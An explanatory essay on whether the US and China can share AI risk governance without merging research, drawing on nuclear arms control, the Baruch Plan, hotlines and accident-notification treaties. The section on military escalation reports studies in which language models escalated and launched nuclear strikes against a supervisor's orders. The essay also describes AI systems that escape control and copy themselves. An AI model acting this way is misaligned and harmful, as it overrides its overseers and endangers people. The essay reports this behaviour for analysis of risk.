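# Whether leading AI nations can share responsibility for managing AI while keeping their research separate: precedents from nuclear and biological arms control

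## What shared responsibility without shared research means

The United States and China have the world's two most advanced artificial intelligence programmes, and each regards the other's as a threat. They also face some of the same dangers from the technology, and neither can deal with all of them alone. The question is whether rivals can manage those dangers together while keeping their research separate. States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons after 1945 and later with biological weapons. Their responses included hotlines, treaties and inspections. Some led to decades of mutual checking, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons.

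*Shared responsibility* means that states accept common duties for managing AI risk while each keeps its own laboratories, models and secrets. For example, states could promise to warn each other of serious accidents or agree to a common limit on the size of new AI systems. *Merged research*, by contrast, means that states develop AI in one jointly owned or jointly run programme, as in proposals for an international AI laboratory.

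*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between *coordination*, in which parties pursue agreed goals independently and in parallel, and *collaboration*, in which they do the work jointly. It uses *cooperation* for both. Its example of coordination is a statement from Seoul in which ministers of 27 countries and the European Union declared a shared intent to steer AI towards beneficial uses, with no joint project attached. For collaboration, it cites a safety-testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together.

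The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. Merged research is collaboration on the technology itself. Shared responsibility is mostly coordination, but it can include some collaboration, especially on tools for checking compliance. For example, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for measuring nuclear tests while their weapons laboratories stayed closed to each other.

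Bucknall and colleagues list four motives rivals have had for cooperating on sensitive technology. Three are risks that no single state can manage, a leader's interest in making a rival's equipment safer, and the wish to reduce uncertainty about what the other side is doing. These can all apply between states that share no research. The fourth is cost, since states pool money and expertise when a project is too big for one of them, as with the International Space Station or the ITER fusion reactor. Only cost gives states a reason to merge research, and it is a weak motive in AI because both leading states can pay for their own programmes.

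Below the level of governments, Americans and Chinese already do a lot of research together. They co-author more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been American authors' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety. Microsoft also opened a research institute in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. American joint ventures substantially boosted China's technology industry, which helps explain why officials in Washington are now suspicious of such ties.

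### How close the two programmes are

The gap between American and Chinese AI models depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Other measurements suggest that American and Chinese models are almost level. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the performance gap as effectively closed, with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the gap at around 3% in October. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), it practically matched the most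 advanced model from the American company Anthropic at a fraction of the price. In one trial, building a website for a fictional coffee shop cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Stanford tracked the gap through Arena scores, which rate the relative performance of language models in points. Fortune (2026) reported that the best American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A gap of a few per cent in points does not show how long the trailing side needs to close it, and closing it may well take half a year. Models also differ less on everyday tasks than on hard ones. For arms control, the gap in months is more useful, because a government can use it to estimate how much time it could lose before its rival drew level.

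The most recent figures favour the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, by late November 2026 the leading American model scored 65 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the leading Chinese model 47, though part of the gap came from a change in the firm's method. The same article estimated that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightened access to advanced chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be thirteen to fourteen if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American models and published methods. The American lead is clearer in resources. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford data, reported 50 notable American models,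 30 Chinese ones, and American private investment of $285.9 billion, while China led in the most-cited publications and in robots.

The United States leads, probably by six to nine months, which is a short lead to bargain with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

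### Risks that cross borders

Three kinds of danger give both governments a reason to talk. One is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Such a system could spread over computer networks regardless of where it started. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that if one state found a reliable way to stop systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, it might benefit from sharing the method, provided the method revealed nothing sensitive. El Financiero reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. Neither government seemed willing to follow them.

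Misuse by non-state groups is another shared risk. A criminal gang or a terrorist cell might use a capable model to break into computer systems or to plan an attack with a pathogen. A lapse in either the United States or China can harm the other, because anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model. If thieves took the weights from a laboratory in Shanghai, the victims could be in Chicago. The two governments have worked together on a milder problem of this type, money laundering through cryptocurrency.

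The remaining danger is *military escalation*, in which AI in weapons or command systems could push a crisis into a war that neither side wanted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival nations, with options that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. A later study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. These role-playing exercises used general-purpose models and are poor evidence of how a real command system would perform, but they do show that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

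Neither government gains when an AI system escapes its makers' control or a terrorist gets hold of one, but each would like to keep a military advantage. Rules on military AI are therefore likely to need much stronger checks than an agreement to share warnings.

### The vocabulary of arms control

*Arms control* is a set of limits or rules that rivals agree on to reduce the danger from weapons they may keep. It rests on the idea, which Fujimoto and Benz trace to the economist Thomas Schelling, that even enemies can both be better off under some outcomes than under others. Their motives for signing can differ. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one. A state may accept a limit partly because the limit hurts its rival more.

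A *confidence-building measure* is a more modest step, such as notification or data exchange, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what a state may have. One example is an *incident channel*, a standing line by which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for full arms control in AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology, but that confidence-building measures could start sooner.

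*Verification* is the collection and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. A state can do much of this from outside with its own satellites, remote sensors and other instruments, which diplomats call *national technical means*. Other forms need the host's consent. *Safeguards* are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that confirm that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Managed access* is inspection under rules that let the host cover or withhold secrets unrelated to compliance. The Open Skies Treaty, which let member countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, applied the same principle. The planes could carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could examine them before take-off.

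Something is *dual use* if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Nuclear reactors are dual use, and so is most of modern biology. In AI, the dual-use problem begins with *compute*, the processing power developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The same chips can support a hospital's software or a weapons programme.

### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

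Arms control has been rare, even though arms are expensive. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states resist opening up to inspectors because inspectors see more than they need to verify a deal. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also teach the visitor how to attack the base. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

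Any agreement therefore has to pass two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay:

G < p × L

Here G is what a state would gain by cheating, p is the chance that the other side detects it, and L is what the cheat loses if caught. The second is that the monitoring needed to reach that p must not cost more than the agreement is worth:

S < B

S stands for the harm a state suffers from the secrets that monitoring exposes, and B for the benefit it gets from cooperation.

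To use invented numbers, if G is 10 and L is 40, p must exceed 10/40, or 0.25, so the monitors need a better than one-in-four chance of catching a violation. If B is 8, the agreement is feasible when inspections good enough to meet that threshold expose secrets worth 6, but not when they expose secrets worth 9, even though they would catch cheats just as well. Since S normally rises with p, monitoring has to be high enough to meet the first condition and low enough to meet the second, and sometimes no such level exists.

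This simplifies a formal model by Coe and Vaynman, and the first condition follows the original closely. In their model, a state can try to build a weapon in secret. In each period the project succeeds with probability q, and if it has not succeeded, the monitors catch it with probability m. The chance that the cheating becomes known is then p = q + m(1 − q). The gain G is the expected advantage from the new weapon minus the cost of building it, and the loss L is the cheat's share of what the deal was saving both sides. If q is 0.1 in the example above, the monitors need to catch only about one project in six.

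That formula counts a successful secret program as detected, because it assumes that a state with a new weapon will show it off to gain bargaining power. This assumption may not hold for AI. A state that had secretly trained a stronger model might prefer to use it quietly, for espionage or to speed up further research. Then p would depend on m alone, and monitoring would have to provide the full one-in-four chance of detection. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which make any deal harder to sustain because an honest state may be punished.

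The second condition simplifies the original model more than the first does. In the full model, the monitoring state may learn so much that it would rather attack or race ahead than keep the agreement. The monitored state foresees this and refuses to be monitored. Two AI powers would each monitor the other, and Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

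Historical cases illustrate the two conditions. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work, so violations were likely to be detected without revealing other secrets. Limits on aircraft failed because factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain did not want inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty feared that other countries would discover what the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard".

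Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the harsher case. United Nations inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes, which was also in charge of his personal safety. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, reportedly with the help of spies on the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict over secrets. That claim is hard to test because the United States may have had other reasons to invade. There is better support for the narrower finding that a state with nothing to hide about its weapons can still have good reason to turn inspectors away.

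### Which technologies pass

The values of p and S depend partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied whether an observer can tell the military use of each of 24 weapons technologies from its civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy have adopted it. If an observer can't tell the uses apart, monitors must look more closely to reach the same p. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspector will learn about other things, which raises S.

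| | Few uses, kept apart from other systems | Many uses across the forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: inspections must be intrusive, and states accept them | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

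Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Space technology ended up there over time. Early satellites did few things and were easy to tell apart, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, spacecraft that could repair satellites could also wreck them, and both the armed forces and private companies had come to depend on satellites. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States insisted that the shuttle was harmless but could not find an acceptable way to prove it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

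The table also shows a difference between nuclear and biological arms control, the two kinds of precedent that matter most for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn a lot about a country's nuclear activities but little about its other capabilities. In a biological laboratory, they may see a drug company's most valuable secrets and still be unable to tell whether the work is peaceful. Vaynman and Volpe group AI with biology because they expect military and civilian AI to look alike from the outside, with any difference buried in the code, and they expect states to refuse access to code that is used in so much else. They recommend regulating what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, although this means some violations would be discovered only after the damage was done.

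If they are right, the nuclear successes are a poor guide to AI. But their evidence on this point is thinner than their confidence suggests. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and the study left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors. AI is largely a supporting technology, so the forecast extends the theory to a kind of case the study did not test. The forecast also concerns access to the inner workings of AI systems. An agreement that counted chips, or only required warnings of accidents, would require far less access and might succeed where a limit on algorithms would fail. Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful for a similar reason. They judge that rivals could cooperate on verification methods and common safety protocols at less risk than on shared computing infrastructure or tests of dangerous capabilities, because work on the first two can often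 stay within what both sides already know.

Nobody can measure G, L, S or B for a real negotiation, and governments will disagree about them even in private. The test is still useful for comparing cases, because the historical record often shows which of the two conditions failed. It also assumes that both governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that questions of monitoring and espionage matter only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. An arrangement can meet both conditions and still never be agreed because one government expects to do better by waiting.

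## The 1946 plan for one atomic authority, and proposals for a joint AI laboratory

Governments have seriously considered merging dangerous research at least once. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology to an international body. The offer grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard et al., 1946), a study by five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two men who chaired the work.

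### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants concluded unanimously that there was no prospect of security in a system where each country ran its own atomic industry, promised not to make bombs and let international inspectors check. This was the obvious approach, and they had considered it first and studied it in some detail.

One technical reason was that most of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb. An inspector at a reactor would see plutonium either way and would have to guess what its owner meant to do with it. Checking properly would take an enormous staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant of one type used to separate out the explosive form of uranium. The inspectors would have to check gauges, account books and people, including where scientists and perhaps even students were working. They would also see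 industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. The job would be dreary, so good scientists would not want it, and inspectors who did no research might not recognise a new way of making bomb material.

The consultants gave more weight to rivalry. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start a secret programme, and they thought no inspectors, however skilled, could cope with that pressure. So they looked for a way to take the dangerous work away from individual nations.

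### What the Authority would have owned

The 1946 plan was to create an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make explosive material in quantity, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

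Countries and companies would keep the rest of the field. They could use radioactive material in medicine and science, build small research reactors, and run power stations on *denatured* fuel, which is mixed with other material to make it unusable in a bomb. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to be open to countries and companies. The plan thus merged only the dangerous research, and it depended on being able to tell which research was dangerous. But denaturing is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, so some of the power stations left under national control would have been more dangerous than the plan assumed.

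Ownership was supposed to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would no longer have to judge what its owner planned to do with the ore. The inspectors would also be the Authority's own scientists and engineers, who would know the technology at least as well as the people they were checking.

The plan also covered the possibility that a government would seize the Authority's plants. The Authority could not defend them against their host countries, so it would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs and would not be at a disadvantage.

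### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he chose a delegate he trusted to defend American interests. The delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and said that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He reasoned that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

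Baruch also settled when the United States would stop making bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

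Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His plan would ban atomic weapons at once and require their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The plan had few provisions for checking compliance, and in October the delegation's scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned Moscow that this made the Soviet position look weak. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's personal archive.

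At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The American government's account, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

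### Why it failed

The most basic difficulty was who would give up an advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of how far its atomic research had got and of how much uranium and thorium it had. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories, bombers and bases until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its advantage first, by destroying its bombs before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building any.

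Smaller steps might have reduced the risk but could not remove it, because the two sides were trading different things. A country could rebuild a dismantled bomb but could not make a mine's location secret again after disclosing it. The United States could not take back secrets it had shared either, and Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival as much as a year in a five-year programme.

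Soviet secrecy was a separate obstacle. The consultants wanted the Authority's geologists to have a permanent right to re-survey any region, but Stalin's government saw extensive foreign access as a fundamental danger. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, monitoring would have exposed secrets worth more than the agreement. Joint ownership would not have solved this problem, because the Authority's staff would have worked inside the country permanently.

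Moscow also had reason to fear that its rivals would dominate the Authority. The ten votes for the plan in the Commission suggest how often the Soviet Union would have lost in a body where it had no veto. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. Baruch's stand on the veto probably increased Soviet fears and gained little, because, as Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway, and the only real sanction was war.

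No version of the plan may have been able to succeed. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, where the United States was rapidly withdrawing troops. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and that by the middle of 1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what two governments could do if they both wanted to merge their research, though it is better evidence about the obstacles they would meet.

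### The case for a joint AI laboratory

The idea has come back with AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries together own and run the best AI laboratory in the world. Their argument goes like this:

1. A country with a big enough lead in AI could gain military dominance that its rival could never undo.
2. A country that is falling behind therefore has a reason to attack while it still can.
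3. Agreeing not to build advanced AI would remove the danger but cost too much. Nuclear disarmament frees money for better uses, whereas giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up new medicines, inventions and wealth.
4. The leader could share its models instead, since copying software costs almost nothing. But its rival could not be sure that it was not keeping a better model secret.
5. If both countries own the leading laboratory, each knows that it has the best model there is. Neither falls behind, so neither has this reason to attack.

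The laboratory would combine leading companies from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split roughly equally the *inference compute* used to run finished models, because a model is worth much less to a country that can run only a few copies. Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be safer, since neither country would have to neglect safety for fear of losing time.

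Most other plans for merging are less developed. Some people want an international AI centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund. CERN is a poor model for rivals, though, because its members' security does not depend on keeping ahead of one another in particle physics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, on the grounds that new technologies may need a solution on that scale.

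### The joint laboratory tested against 1946

In one way, a joint laboratory would be easier to set up than the Atomic Development Authority. The consultants' plan had to spread plants around the world so that nobody would gain by seizing them. Software needs no such arrangement, and if the laboratory collapsed, both countries could keep copies of the same model.

The claim that a country that falls behind will be tempted to attack is weaker. The Soviet Union was years behind in 1946 and faced a rival with a weapon that could destroy cities, yet it built its own bomb rather than attack or accept joint ownership. This is only one case, and AI could be different. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that nobody can yet see a similar point in AI. A country that expected never to catch up might take risks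 that Stalin did not need to take. Still, a country that falls behind is more likely to try harder, as China is already doing.

A joint laboratory would also leave the problem of secret models, since either government could take the joint model home and improve it where the other could not see. The 1946 plan guarded against this by outlawing national work on anything dangerous. Goldstein and Salib propose no such ban. They rely on the laboratory staying ahead because it has the best people and the most compute, which will only happen if both governments send their resources there. Each would want to check that the other had, so the merger would need much of the inspection it was meant to replace. A ban would help, but it would be harder to enforce than the 1946 ban would have been, because businesses all over the world use AI chips, while uranium had few commercial uses at the time.

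The United States would now worry more than China about having to give up an advantage first. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal to lock in one country's lead as fair. A joint laboratory would instead give away the American lead on the day it opened. It could hardly do so in stages, because it would need American researchers' best methods from the start to be the best in the world. If China later withdrew, its researchers would keep what they had learned. China would take a risk too, because it would have to trust the United States, which restricts its access to advanced chips, to hand over a fair share of compute.

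Goldstein and Salib do not say which country would host the laboratory or who would decide when the two governments disagreed. These questions resemble the dispute over the veto, but they would matter more here because the laboratory would constantly make new decisions. If each government can block a training run, the laboratory may fall behind private companies. If neither can, each has to accept that it may sometimes be overruled on a technology it considers vital to its security.

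Commentators disagree about what to conclude from the failure of the 1946 plan. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes the failure as a sign that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity, and wants agreements designed to make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The second reading fits the history better, because the governments that could not agree on one Authority agreed in 1957 to create the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which left national programmes in place.

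Supporters of merging can reply that separate programmes also leave the race in place. This was the consultants' main point, and it applies to AI, where two governments could exchange warnings and admit inspectors while their laboratories still cut corners to stay ahead. After the Baruch Plan failed, the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and later inspection agreements came too late to prevent the danger of those years.

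But the consultants were too sure that inspection of separate programmes could not work. Argentina and Brazil later showed that it could. The reply is a serious objection to any agreement that claims to have made the race safe, but a weak one to an incident channel, because neither government has to give up its lead to send a warning.

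## Hotlines and accident notification between nuclear rivals

In June 1963, after years of fruitless disarmament talks, the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement on nuclear danger, which set up a direct telegraph line between their heads of government. Over the next 25 years they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, keep their warships from colliding and announce missile tests. None of these agreements limited either side's weapons or allowed inspections. They require each side to reveal less than any other kind of arms control does, so they are the easiest test of whether rivals can share responsibility while keeping their secrets.

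### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had to write to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers at one point received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. Negotiations on a direct link had stalled earlier that year. The United States proposed one again in December, and the Soviet Union accepted within four months.

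The agreement, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), sets up the link for emergencies and requires each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. It does not define an emergency. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the Americans saw no need to list the occasions in advance, though they had in mind a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Neither leader has to send a message, and the sender decides what to put in it.

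The link carried text because phone calls might have led to outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations. Each side made the code tapes for its own messages and handed them over through the other side's embassy in its own capital, so neither had to reveal a cipher it used elsewhere.

In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) count 11 known uses of the hotline during the Cold War. The first was during the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, some of them Soviet allies, and it is the only one whose messages scholars can easily read. President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 20 messages in six days. The line worked as intended on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, and Kosygin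 passed the news to Egypt.

At other times the hotline did little good. Neither side used it in the three weeks before the war, as tension rose quickly. On 10 June, Kosygin used it to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, an American diplomat checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the crisis eased, partly because Israel had by then taken the land it wanted.

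Miller concludes that a hotline is only a channel, which leaders can use to calm a crisis or make it worse. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message to pressure Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The hotline's speed created another problem. On 10 June the Soviet leadership sent a KGB officer to sound out an American official about how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. The two men met over lunch, too late for the answer to affect the leaders' exchange. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis because other diplomatic channels cannot keep up with it.

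### Warnings of nuclear accidents

In September 1971 the two governments agreed on some events that they would have to report. Under the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which the State Department publishes, each must tell the other immediately about:

- an accident, unauthorised act or other unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects that its missile warning system detects;
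- signs of interference with that system or its communications.

Urgent messages go over the hotline. Each side must also announce in advance any launch of a missile that will cross its borders toward the other.

The duty to report accidents and alarms applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that for itself. A government could therefore decide not to report a bomb lost over its own territory. The agreement also does not specify what a warning must contain, and it leaves each side to improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", so neither side has to explain how its weapons work or who guards them.

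The agreement let Washington decide whether a false alarm in its own warning system had created a risk worth reporting. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts several such alarms in 1979 and 1980, including reports that more than a thousand missiles were on their way. After newspapers reported the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain.

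### The agreement between the two navies

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were bumping into each other, and their aircraft were making threatening passes over the other side's ships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for these encounters. According to FAS's summary, crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, shine lights at their bridges or drop objects near them, and ships conducting surveillance must keep a safe distance.

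The agreement produces two kinds of message. One is a public notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. It identifies an area to avoid but need not disclose that the danger is a missile test. The other is a complaint about a specific incident, which one navy sends the other through the naval attaché in its capital. The navies meet every year to review the complaints. Neither has to reveal where its ships are going, what they carry or why they are there.

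The system faced a hard test in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and complained of eight violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in about two weeks. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that American officials considered postponing the annual review in protest. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim that the agreement was void. The delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social events, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

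The meetings also changed how crews behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a review, and that the US Navy had changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This evidence comes mostly from American naval officials, who had reason to be proud of the agreement. Better relations in the 1970s may also have helped, but relations were bad again by 1985, so détente is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

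The agreement has not prevented every dangerous encounter. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low passes close to the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies still held their annual review in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

### Notices of missile launches

A missile test can look like the start of an attack. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required notice only of launches towards the other country, and the naval notices did not have to mention missiles. In May 1988 the two governments agreed to notify each other of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea.

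The State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* shows how precisely negotiators can define what a warning must reveal and what it can keep secret. The launching side gives the planned date, the launch area and the warheads' impact area at least 24 hours ahead. For a missile launched from a submarine, it only has to name the sea or the quarter of the ocean where the launch will take place. This keeps the other side from mistaking the launch for an attack without telling it enough to find the submarine. The launching side also decides how large to make the impact area, which helps to hide the missile's accuracy.

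The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two national offices that the governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Each government runs and staffs its own centre, and a direct link connects the two. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, their messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, and either side may send extra information as a gesture of goodwill.

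The centres exchange routine notices around the clock and have no role in managing crises, so they do not depend on a leader being available. In 1967, by contrast, the Soviet side asked more than once when Johnson would be at the hotline machine, as an ambassador recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. On 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, and staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Measurements elsewhere and the wind direction soon pointed to the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked, Soviet officials said they knew of no accident.

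At about nine that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. It confirmed an accident and a damaged reactor but gave no radiation levels and no advice to people abroad. The hotline had been working for over 20 years, but nothing obliged Moscow to use it for a reactor accident. The 1971 agreement did not apply because no weapon was involved and there was no obvious risk of war.

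The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion. A country must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and may reach another country in amounts that matter for safety there. It must notify the countries at risk immediately, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then add what it knows about the cause, the size and content of the release, the weather and any protective measures. These reports contain much more than a launch notice, but most of it is information that neighbours need to protect their people. The convention does not give neighbours a right to inspect the plant.

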